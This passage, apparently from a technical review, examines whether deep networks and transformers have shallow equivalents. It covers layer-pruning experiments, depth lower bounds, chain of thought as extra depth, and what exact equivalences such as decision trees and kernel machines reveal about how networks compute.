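The convolutional students give a fairer test of depth. A student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million. But the best student had only five hidden layers and reached 92.6% accuracy, nearly matching the best single teacher network, which had ten and reached 92.8%.

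The later study therefore limits Ba and Caruana's conclusion. Imitation can remove some hidden layers, but on these images, students of similar size with only one or two hidden layers were clearly less accurate than the deep network. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that failing to train an accurate shallow student doesn't prove that none exists.

Both studies are now history. They predate the transformer, the design behind current language models, and it needs a separate analysis.

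### Why the exact ReLU theorems do not cover transformers

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, each token in the prompt has a vector of numbers, called its residual stream, and a series of blocks updates this vector. In the form given by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, each block makes two additions to the vector x:

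x̂ = x + Attention(Norm(x)), followed by x′ = x̂ + MLP(Norm(x̂)).

Attention collects information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a network with one hidden layer, processes each token separately. Papers usually call the whole block a layer, so an "80-layer" model has 80 rounds of attention and 80 MLPs.

Brunck and colleagues' theorem covers only piecewise linear functions, and three parts of a transformer are not piecewise linear:

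- Attention gives each token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides exp(s) for each token by the sum over all tokens. With two tokens whose scores are s and 0, the first gets weight 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is a smooth curve. Attention then multiplies these weights by other quantities that also depend on the input.
- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. When the input moves along a straight line that misses the origin, the output moves along an arc.
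- Many MLPs use smooth activations instead of ReLU.

A ReLU network can still approximate a transformer on a bounded domain. It can even match the transformer exactly on a finite list of prompts, because one wide hidden layer can fit any finite set of points. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so a network that matched the transformer on all of them this way would essentially be a lookup table too large to build.

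### Removing blocks

Each block adds something to the residual stream, so a model still runs if some blocks are missing. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed groups of consecutive blocks from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the group whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, then trained the model a little further to repair the damage.

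On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy stayed almost flat as blocks were removed, then suddenly fell to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after removing 45% to 55% of the blocks in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. The repaired models' errors in predicting ordinary text grew slowly and steadily through those points.

Performance on mathematics was much less robust. Removing any number of blocks from Llama 2 70B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Gromov and colleagues think this is more likely because the later blocks matter for reasoning itself than because errors build up in long answers. Their evidence is that accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first.

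Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the blocks from a Llama 3.1 model and retrained it on the original model's answers. The retrained model kept nearly 90% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests where it had to write the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

They also used a simple arithmetic test with questions that need only a single-digit answer, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" The first row of the table gives the average for three models on this test. The other rows give GSM8K scores after retraining on GSM8K problems.

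| Test | Original | Blocks removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit arithmetic | 72.5% | 29% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The arithmetic result shows that pruning can damage short answers too. In one example, a pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Pruned models also mismatched brackets more often when writing programs. By contrast, removing a single block usually had little effect on summarising.

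More training doesn't necessarily repair the damage from removing blocks. Minitron is a public model made by removing half the blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. They caution that Minitron's developers reported stronger results after several more stages of training.

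The studies seem to disagree about HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Gromov and colleagues used it to test common-sense reasoning and found that the score started to fall as soon as they removed any blocks. Shrestha and colleagues grouped it with the multiple-choice tests whose scores recover well. A slow decline that starts immediately would fit both accounts.

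Even if a model can do without some of its blocks, it may still need the others. Llama 2 70B has 80 blocks, so removing half still leaves 40 attention layers and 40 MLPs. A drop in accuracy after removing blocks also doesn't prove that a model trained with fewer blocks would do as badly, because the remaining blocks were trained to work with the missing ones.

### Reordering, parallel running and linear replacements

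Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed how the middle blocks of the 32-block Llama 2 7B ran, without retraining the model. They skipped these blocks, reversed or shuffled their order, or ran them on the same input and averaged the results. On most tests, performance declined gradually as they changed more blocks. Reversing the order did less damage than skipping the blocks, so a block can contribute even in the wrong place.

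The middle blocks are not interchangeable, however. Replacing them all with copies of the central block did more damage than any other change. Mathematical and abstract reasoning declined fastest under most of the changes. Running the blocks in parallel caused a gradual decline on every test except GSM8K.

*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* runs neighbouring blocks in pairs, which is closer to a direct exchange of depth for width. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that this worked better than running longer stretches in parallel, and that groups of three did less well. If f and g are the additions made by two consecutive blocks, running them in order gives

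x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)),

while running them in parallel gives x + f(x) + g(x). The results are close if f adds little, or if g hardly responds to what f added. The pair then acts roughly like one block of twice the width. Grouping more blocks means ignoring more of these interactions.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) kept every block but replaced the MLP in one block at a time with an affine map fitted to that MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens. It measured the resulting increase in perplexity, which reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

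| Model | Parameters | Cheapest replacement tested | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 162 million | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In Pythia 2.8B, the MLP that could not be replaced was in the first block. In the GPT-2 models, a simple classifier could choose between the MLP and the affine map for each token. It used the map for 25% to 56% of tokens and made the models less than 1% worse. The choice depended on context, since a list of tokens that needed the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles was almost useless for another set.

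Replacing many MLPs with affine maps at once may hurt performance substantially, even if replacing any one of them does little harm. With some retraining, GPT-2 Medium could use affine maps in 5 of its 24 blocks with no loss of performance. A longer run with four affine maps lowered perplexity by 10.2%, which Balogh takes as evidence that the original MLPs were harmful. But ordinary fine-tuning of the unmodified model lowered it by 14.8%, so the affine maps alone don't explain the improvement. A version that chose between the affine map and the original MLP for each token lowered it by 17.3%. In all of these models, attention remains nonlinear and still links the tokens in every block.

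Other researchers ask whether models should have fewer, wider blocks from the start. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) notes that 10 blocks of width 8,192 and 80 blocks of width 2,900 both give about 8 billion parameters. It fits a formula to trained models and concludes that adding blocks beyond a critical depth makes results worse, and that this depth grows as the width to the power 0.44. Doubling the width would raise the critical depth by only 36%. If the formula also holds above 7 billion parameters, models such as GPT-3, with 96 blocks, are 3.6 to 4.9 times too deep. They should have fewer blocks for the same number of parameters, but still far more than one or two.

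### Whether harder problems use more blocks

If a model solved problems step by step across its blocks, it should use later blocks for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, by skipping one block at a time and measuring how much the later blocks' contributions changed.

Blocks in the first half strongly affected later ones. Blocks in the second half had little effect on one another and almost none on the predictions for future tokens. They did affect the current prediction, apparently by adjusting the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Harder mathematics problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift computation to later blocks. This comparison used 20 examples per level of difficulty.

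They also tested whether a deeper model performs new kinds of calculation. They used affine maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best matches were between blocks at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same calculation over more blocks. Yet across 132 public models, the deeper ones generally scored better, even after allowing for other differences in scale.

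*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds that models don't use a larger share of their blocks on harder tasks. The share stays about the same in models trained to write long chains of reasoning and in larger models, so a model with twice as many blocks uses about twice as many.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests why extra blocks can help even when they don't build on one another. If many blocks make similar, partly independent corrections, their errors average out, and the model improves slowly as the number of blocks grows.

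Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found some evidence that a task's difficulty affects how much depth a transformer uses. They used short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships and answer with one word, such as "grandson". Earlier studies had averaged their measurements over every token of longer answers, which could hide extra work on a few difficult tokens.

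Curth and colleagues first decoded the residual stream after each block as if that block were the last. In several of the larger models, plausible answers appeared a few blocks earlier for shorter chains of relationships than for longer ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. They then changed one relationship in a story, copied the original internal vector back in at a single token and block, and checked whether this restored the original answer. This showed where the model was using that information. Models generally spread this work over more blocks when the chains were longer.

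The pattern was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the training wasn't designed to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used more blocks for later steps of a calculation. The limited use of depth in pretrained models may therefore come partly from how they were trained.

### Following a chain of pointers

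Some tasks do require a transformer to have more blocks. Suppose each position in a list points to an earlier position, except position 1, which points to itself. The task is to start at position 9 and follow four pointers. In the list below, the path is 9 → 8 → 6 → 5 → 3.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
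| After 2 hops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After 4 hops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Attention can look up a pointer. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and the score between two tokens measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Position 9 holds the number 8, so its query can match the key of position 8, and it receives the value stored there. If the correct position scores 10 higher than each of 99 others, softmax gives it 99.6% of the weight.

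A network that follows one pointer per block needs four blocks for four hops, but it can do the same in two by updating all positions in parallel. In the first block, each position looks up the pointer held at its destination, which gives its two-hop destination. In the second, it looks up the two-hop result held there, which gives its four-hop destination. Each further block doubles the distance, so about ten blocks are enough for 1,000 hops.

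Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) analysed a similar task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. From the current token, the model finds the previous occurrence of the same token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this k times. They showed that a depth of order log k is enough and that efficient transformers need at least that order of depth. In transformers trained on the task, the required depth also scaled with log k, and the models learned a method close to the one in the proof.

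The analysis compares a transformer to a group of computers that each hold part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. Each round corresponds to a fixed number of transformer blocks. The lower bound relies on an unproved conjecture that such computers need about log N rounds to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. Under the same conjecture, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that a class of problems about networks of points needs logarithmic depth, unless the transformer is very wide or receives an enormous number of extra blank tokens.

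Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, or track the state of a simple machine as it reads a string of symbols. Each symbol the machine reads acts as a rule that turns one state into another. Combining neighbouring rules in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, handles n symbols in about log₂ n rounds.

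Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a lower bound for any fixed number of blocks without relying on a conjecture. Their task applies L functions in turn:

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1)).

The prompt gives the functions in reverse order and the query w₁, …, w_L at the end. As in most current language models, no token can use information from later tokens, so the tokens that describe the functions have no access to the query and can't combine steps in advance the way the pointers do.

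L + 1 blocks can solve this task with a size that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the prompt length. L blocks can't solve it if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations) per block, d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits per number. If tokens could see the whole prompt, about log L blocks would be enough.

This bound does not apply to prompts of realistic length. For one block, the exponent is 1/16, so with H × d = 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, the theorem applies only if the prompt has more than 10⁸¹ tokens. But it does separate every fixed number of blocks from the next. A similar result for deeper ReLU networks on ordinary inputs would settle old questions about threshold circuits. Chen and colleagues avoid that barrier because their proof relies on tokens being unable to attend to later tokens.

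These lower bounds also count rounds of attention, in which tokens exchange information, rather than hidden layers. They hold even if the model can do any calculation within a token, so replacing every MLP with an exact shallow equivalent would not reduce the number of rounds needed.

### Written steps as extra depth

A model can also do more steps in series by writing them out, a method known as chain of thought. In the pointer task, it can write 8, then 6, then 5, then 3, looking up one pointer for each number. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next, so the calculation starts again at the first block with a new intermediate result. If a model has 80 blocks and writes 1,000 tokens, information can pass through up to 80,000 blocks in series.

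Chen and colleagues prove that one block is enough for their task if the model can write L intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a more general result. Without written steps, transformers with a fixed number of blocks and a fixed number of bits per number can solve only problems that AND/OR circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can. These transformers can't tell whether a long input has an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, they can solve anything that a circuit with T gates can. In experiments, written steps helped most when the model had few blocks.

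*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that letting a transformer write out intermediate steps adds little power if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that repeatedly composing functions requires a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem size.

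Writing out steps also passes on less information than the residual stream does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Csordás and colleagues add that a model may not learn to write out steps that rarely appear in its training text, such as routine arithmetic.

Written steps also can't replace depth efficiently on every task. In the pointer task, ten blocks can cover 1,000 hops because they process every position at once, while writing one hop at a time takes 1,000 tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove that shallow transformers with chain of thought can't solve their version of the task efficiently, because they lose the advantage of parallelism.

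## What an equivalent shallow network does and does not tell about a learned one

Some researchers draw a further conclusion from exact conversions. If a deep network equals something simpler, they argue, it is really just that simpler thing, and anyone who understands the simpler thing understands the network. Versions of this argument exist for shallow networks, decision trees, kernel machines and matrices. The argument needs three premises:

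- The network and its simpler equivalent give the same output for every input in question.
- A person can follow how the equivalent produces its outputs.
- The network produces its outputs in the same way as the equivalent.

### A list of regions

Villani and Schoots call their converted network a "white box" because its weights show every linear region and its affine map. One benefit they claim is exact SHAP values. SHAP, a popular method, divides a model's output among its inputs by replacing some inputs with typical values and measuring how the output changes. For an affine map, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the input's value minus its average. In the small network worked out by hand earlier, the first output is 3 − 5x₁ where both units are on. If x₁ is 0.1 and its average in that region is 0.4, x₁ contributes −5 × (0.1 − 0.4) = 1.5.

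Because this average covers only one region, the value compares an input with other inputs in that region, not with the data as a whole. The formula can also fail if the region isn't box-shaped. For example, the points (1, 2) and (3, 4) both satisfy x₁ < x₂, but replacing the first coordinate of (1, 2) with 3 gives (3, 2), which doesn't. If that condition marks the edge of the region, a different affine map may apply at (3, 2).

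A short list of regions can be readable. Villani and Schoots trained a network with 16 hidden units on two measurements of iris flowers, and all the test flowers fell into five regions. But Gaines and Bi's networks with 64 units and five inputs had about 5 million regions, too many to read. Explaining a single output doesn't require the list, because the activation pattern for that input already gives its affine map.

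### A decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that any network with piecewise linear activations equals a decision tree, and concludes that this makes the "black-box" view of networks obsolete. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to a leaf holding the result. In Aytekin's tree, each test checks whether one unit is on, and each leaf holds the affine map for the resulting activation pattern.

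The same small network gives a tree that tests first whether −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive, then whether x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 is. For the input (1, 0), the answers are no and yes, which lead to the leaf 1 − x₁ − 2x₂ and the correct first output, 0. The tree is therefore the same list of regions, arranged so that one can look up an input.

A decision tree with one level per hidden unit has up to 2ᴺ leaves for a network with N hidden units. Aytekin points out that 64 filters in the first layer alone give 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Deleting leaves that no input can reach doesn't change the tree's output. Aytekin also suggests deleting leaves that no training example reaches, but the smaller tree no longer equals the network on inputs that would have led to those leaves.

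In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues extend the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and provide a faster algorithm. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, since each test can involve many inputs. For a 28-by-28 image, a single test can have 784 weights. They therefore reduce the tree to a score for each input's importance, but report that image tasks may still be too large for the method.

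In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee use the same relationship in the other direction. They build trees from neural networks, because M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves when the leaves share parameters. Since the two are equivalent, an enormous tree of this kind could also be described as a small neural network, which is a far shorter description.

### A kernel machine

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a claim about how a network was trained. A kernel machine is a kernel method, as described earlier, whose prediction for a new input x has the form

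y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_mK(x, x_m) + b.

Here K is the kernel, and each a is the weight given to one of the m training examples. Domingos uses the path kernel, which adds up the neural tangent kernel described earlier over training. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if changes to the network's weights tended to move their outputs together.

The proof starts from one small step of gradient descent, in which each training example changes the weights in proportion to how strongly the loss (the error being minimised) depends on the output for that example. The resulting change in the output at x is also proportional to the tangent kernel between x and the example. Adding these changes over all examples and steps to b, the output before training, gives the trained network's output. The theorem covers any number of layers and any input, but it is exact only in the limit of infinitely small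 steps.

However, the weights a₁, …, a_m depend on x, as Domingos notes in a remark after the proof, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. Suppose that training lasts one unit of time, and one training example pulls with strength 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Take two new inputs, A and B. The tangent kernel between A and this example is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and for B it is 0 and then 1. Both inputs have a path kernel of 0.5 with the example. But the example contributes 0.5 to the output for A and 0.1 to the output for B, so its weight must be 1 for A and 0.2 for B.

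If a third input's tangent kernel with the example is 1 in the first half of training and −1 in the second, the path kernel is zero. The example still contributes 0.4, and no weight multiplied by zero can give that. Domingos gives another version of the formula that avoids this by putting the strength of the pull inside the kernel, which then depends on the training labels as well as on the two inputs. If the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, as it nearly does in extremely wide networks, the problem disappears and the weights no longer depend on x.

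Later papers adjusted the theorem's conditions:

- *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) restates it for models that are twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks.
- *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) makes it exact for steps of ordinary size. The result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step.
- *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends it to step sizes that change during training.

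The path kernel comes from the network's own derivatives at every stage of training, so if the hidden layers learn useful features, those features shape the kernel. The theorem therefore doesn't cast doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of the data, though Domingos thinks it does. For the same reason, the limits on fixed kernels described earlier don't apply to the path kernel.

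Making predictions with the kernel form also takes a lot of computation. With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 steps, one prediction takes 500 million comparisons between lists of derivatives, each with one entry per network weight. The kernel form is more useful for showing how much each training example moved a given output. A decision tree can't show this, because two networks trained differently can compute the same function.

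Shilton, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *From deep to Shallow: Equivalent Forms of Deep Networks*, derive an exact kernel form that doesn't depend on training. For one unit with an exponential activation,

exp(wx) = 1 + wx + w²x²/2 + …,

so the powers of x can serve as fixed features, and the weight w appears only in their coefficients. Repeating this layer by layer moves all the weights to the output. The activation must have a power series that converges everywhere, which ReLU does not, and the list of features is generally infinite. Shilton and colleagues intend this form for analysis and not for direct use.

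### A matrix for each prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, finds matrices that reproduce a language model's output for a given prompt. The method runs the model once, then holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factors in the activations fixed at their values from that run. The output is then linear in the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, with one matrix per token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error is about one in a million. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million entries.

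In a ReLU network, the affine map for one input usually holds throughout a region around it, but Golden's matrices are accurate only for the exact prompt that produced them. The function x² shows why. Fixing one of its two factors at 3 gives 3x, which is correct at x = 3. At x = 3.1, it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61, because it misses about half of the change in x².

For any nonzero input and any output, some matrix turns the input into the output, so the existence of such a matrix alone is not informative. The particular matrices may still be useful. Golden finds that a few directions dominate them, and these directions often correspond to words related to the prediction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest direction corresponds to "most", the model's most likely next word. But the matrices hold the attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why the model gave some tokens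 more weight than others.

### Two equal networks that train differently

Even when an equivalent is exact and small enough to understand, the network may work differently. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a convenient pair:

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The first network has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the second has one hidden layer of two units. Both return 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is greater than 1.

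Each network now takes one gradient descent step on a single example, with input 0.5 and target 1. The loss is half the squared error, the step size is 0.2, and the step updates every weight and bias, including those of the output.

| Input | Both networks before | Two hidden layers after | One hidden layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.255 | 1.410 |
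| 10 | 1 | 1.255 | 2.230 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.255 | 11.455 |

Both units of the deeper network are on at 0.5, so the step changes all of its weights. When x is large enough, its first unit switches off and the output stays at 1.255. In the shallow network, the unit max(0, x − 1) is off at 0.5, so the step doesn't change it. The step makes the other unit steeper, so the two slopes no longer cancel for large x and the output grows without limit.

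Deleting a hidden unit also affects the two networks differently. Deleting either hidden unit of the deeper network makes its output constant, whereas deleting max(0, x − 1) from the shallow one leaves the output correct for every x up to 1.

Their hidden values differ too. At x = 3, the hidden units output 0 and 1 in the deeper network and 3 and 2 in the shallow one. Rounding can therefore affect the two networks differently. At x = 1 billion, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds x − 1 to x, so the shallow network returns 0, while the deeper one correctly returns 1.

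The two networks are functionally equivalent, meaning their outputs match, but they are not mechanistically equivalent, because their intermediate steps differ. An explanation of what a particular hidden unit does describes the mechanism, so it doesn't carry over from one network to the other.

The two networks in this pair have the same number of units, but larger conversions, such as Zimmermann's for the maximum of ten numbers, can also greatly change a network's size and speed.

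### What equality guarantees

Any property that depends only on inputs and outputs carries over between equal networks. If someone proves that one network's output never exceeds 1, the same bound holds for the other. The Lipschitz constant also carries over, as does a proof that changing each pixel by at most 0.01 never changes an image's label. Such a proof may be easier for one of the networks, so an equivalent can be useful even if its mechanism is different. The guarantee covers only the domain on which the networks are equal, and further training of either network ends it. In the example, one training step broke the bound of 1 in both networks.

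If the two networks are only within ε of each other everywhere, a bound on one network's output holds for the other after adding ε, but a bound on its slope may not. For example, a spike that rises to 0.001 over a distance of one millionth has a slope of 1,000, although the function is never more than 0.001 from zero.

Researchers can also use equivalent models to test explanation methods. Monke and colleagues propose applying a method to both a network and its equivalent tree to check whether it assigns the same importance to each input. A method that uses only outputs should give the same scores for both, apart from random sampling error, but one that uses hidden values may not. In their experiments, the scores from common methods such as SHAP differed from those calculated from the tree, and only the tree's scores matched the known answers in simple test cases. They caution that "importance"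 has several meanings, so the comparison may favour their own definition.

Agreement on test data guarantees much less. If two classifiers agree on 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source. This gives no guarantee for inputs from other sources, or for any particular input. For example, adding a unit that outputs zero on all 10,000 test inputs changes none of the test results, however large its effect on other inputs.

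### How hard equality is to check

Two ReLU networks are equal if running them side by side and subtracting their outputs gives zero for every input. This is easy to check with one hidden layer by grouping the units that bend along the same line, as described earlier. Stargalla and colleagues report that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. This means that, given suitable evidence, one can quickly confirm that two networks differ, but no known method can quickly confirm equality in every case.

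*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks agree to within a tolerance ε is also coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found a gap in the part of the proof that deals with evidence for a difference, and describes how to repair it by using an activation pattern as the evidence instead of an input. Once the pattern is fixed, linear programming can find an input where the outputs differ by more than ε.

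The domain matters too. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) considers networks with only three hidden units, inputs of 0 or 1, and a final threshold that makes the output 0 or 1. Deciding whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, because the network can encode the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same total. The inputs determine the groups, and the output is 1 only if the totals match. Such a split exists for 3, 5 and 8 but not for 3, 5 and 9, and no known method can solve the problem quickly for every long list of large numbers.

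*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that having few inputs only partly reduces the time needed to check whether a network always outputs zero. With d inputs and two or more hidden layers, this time grows as a power of the network's size. Under a standard conjecture, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d.

The same bound applies to a version of the title question: whether a given network with two hidden layers has an exact equivalent with one. Two hidden layers are always enough by Brunck and colleagues' theorem, but determining whether one is enough for a particular network may take an impractical amount of time.

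### How much of a network its function determines

Reordering the units in a hidden layer of a ReLU network doesn't change the network's function. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The rescaling still affects training, however. The networks max(0, x) and 10 max(0, 0.1x) are equal, but with the same small learning rate, a gradient step at x = 1 changes the second network's output about 50 times as much, because its output is far more sensitive to the weight inside the ReLU.

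A network is identifiable if reordering and rescaling its units are the only ways to change its weights without changing its function. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe earlier work on this question in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert proved that identifiable networks exist for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. That year, Rolnick and Kording used the boundaries between linear regions to recover a network's weights. A first-layer unit's boundary is straight, but a later unit's boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier unit's, and these bends show how the units are connected.

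Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete answer for networks with two hidden layers, if the first has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. Leaving aside weights with special coincidences, such a network fails to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

- A unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- A unit in the second hidden layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it always acts as an affine map.
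- One first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all other weights into the second layer, and all its biases, are negative.

In the last case, the second layer can hide where a first-layer unit switches on. For example,

max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − 1)

doesn't change if x₁ becomes x₁ + 1 and the −1 becomes −2. At x₁ = 3, the first unit then outputs 4 instead of 3, but the final output is the same for every input.

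For random weights, these cases become rare as the layers get wider. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that between 62% and 82% of randomly weighted networks are identifiable with three units in each hidden layer, and between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten. The share may differ for trained networks, whose weights are not random. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for checking whether two networks of this kind are equal. It doesn't contradict the hardness results, which cover wider first layers and specially chosen weights.

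Checking pairs of neighbouring layers is not enough to show that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers that is not identifiable, even though its first two layers together are, and so are its last two.

Zhang and Bölcskei also compare networks with different architectures. They translate ReLU networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, one form of "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and the matching form of "x or y" is min(1, x + y). They prove that two networks compute the same function on a bounded box of inputs exactly when the rules of the logic can turn one formula into the other in a finite number of steps. This holds for any real weights, apart from certain degenerate networks, if the logic includes rules for multiplying by real numbers.

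One rule, for example, sets "x and not x" to 0, since max(0, x + (1 − x) − 1) = 0. Zhang and Bölcskei use it to remove a branch that never affects a network's output. The theorem doesn't limit the number of steps in a derivation. If a short derivation always existed, anyone given it could quickly confirm equality. Complexity theorists don't expect that to be possible for a coNP-complete problem.

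Networks with the smooth activation tanh can be rewritten in far fewer ways without changing the function they compute. According to Zhang and Bölcskei, their only symmetries come from reordering units and from the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t), which lets one flip the signs of a unit's weights. Neither changes the number of hidden layers, so apart from degenerate cases, a tanh network has no exact equivalent with fewer hidden layers of tanh units.

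Equal outputs can therefore imply the same mechanism, but only under certain conditions. If two ReLU networks have equal outputs and the same architecture, and one of them is identifiable, their hidden units compute the same values up to order and scale, so an explanation of one network's units also applies to the other's. A shallow equivalent of a deep network has a different architecture, so identifiability does not guarantee that its hidden units match the deep network's.
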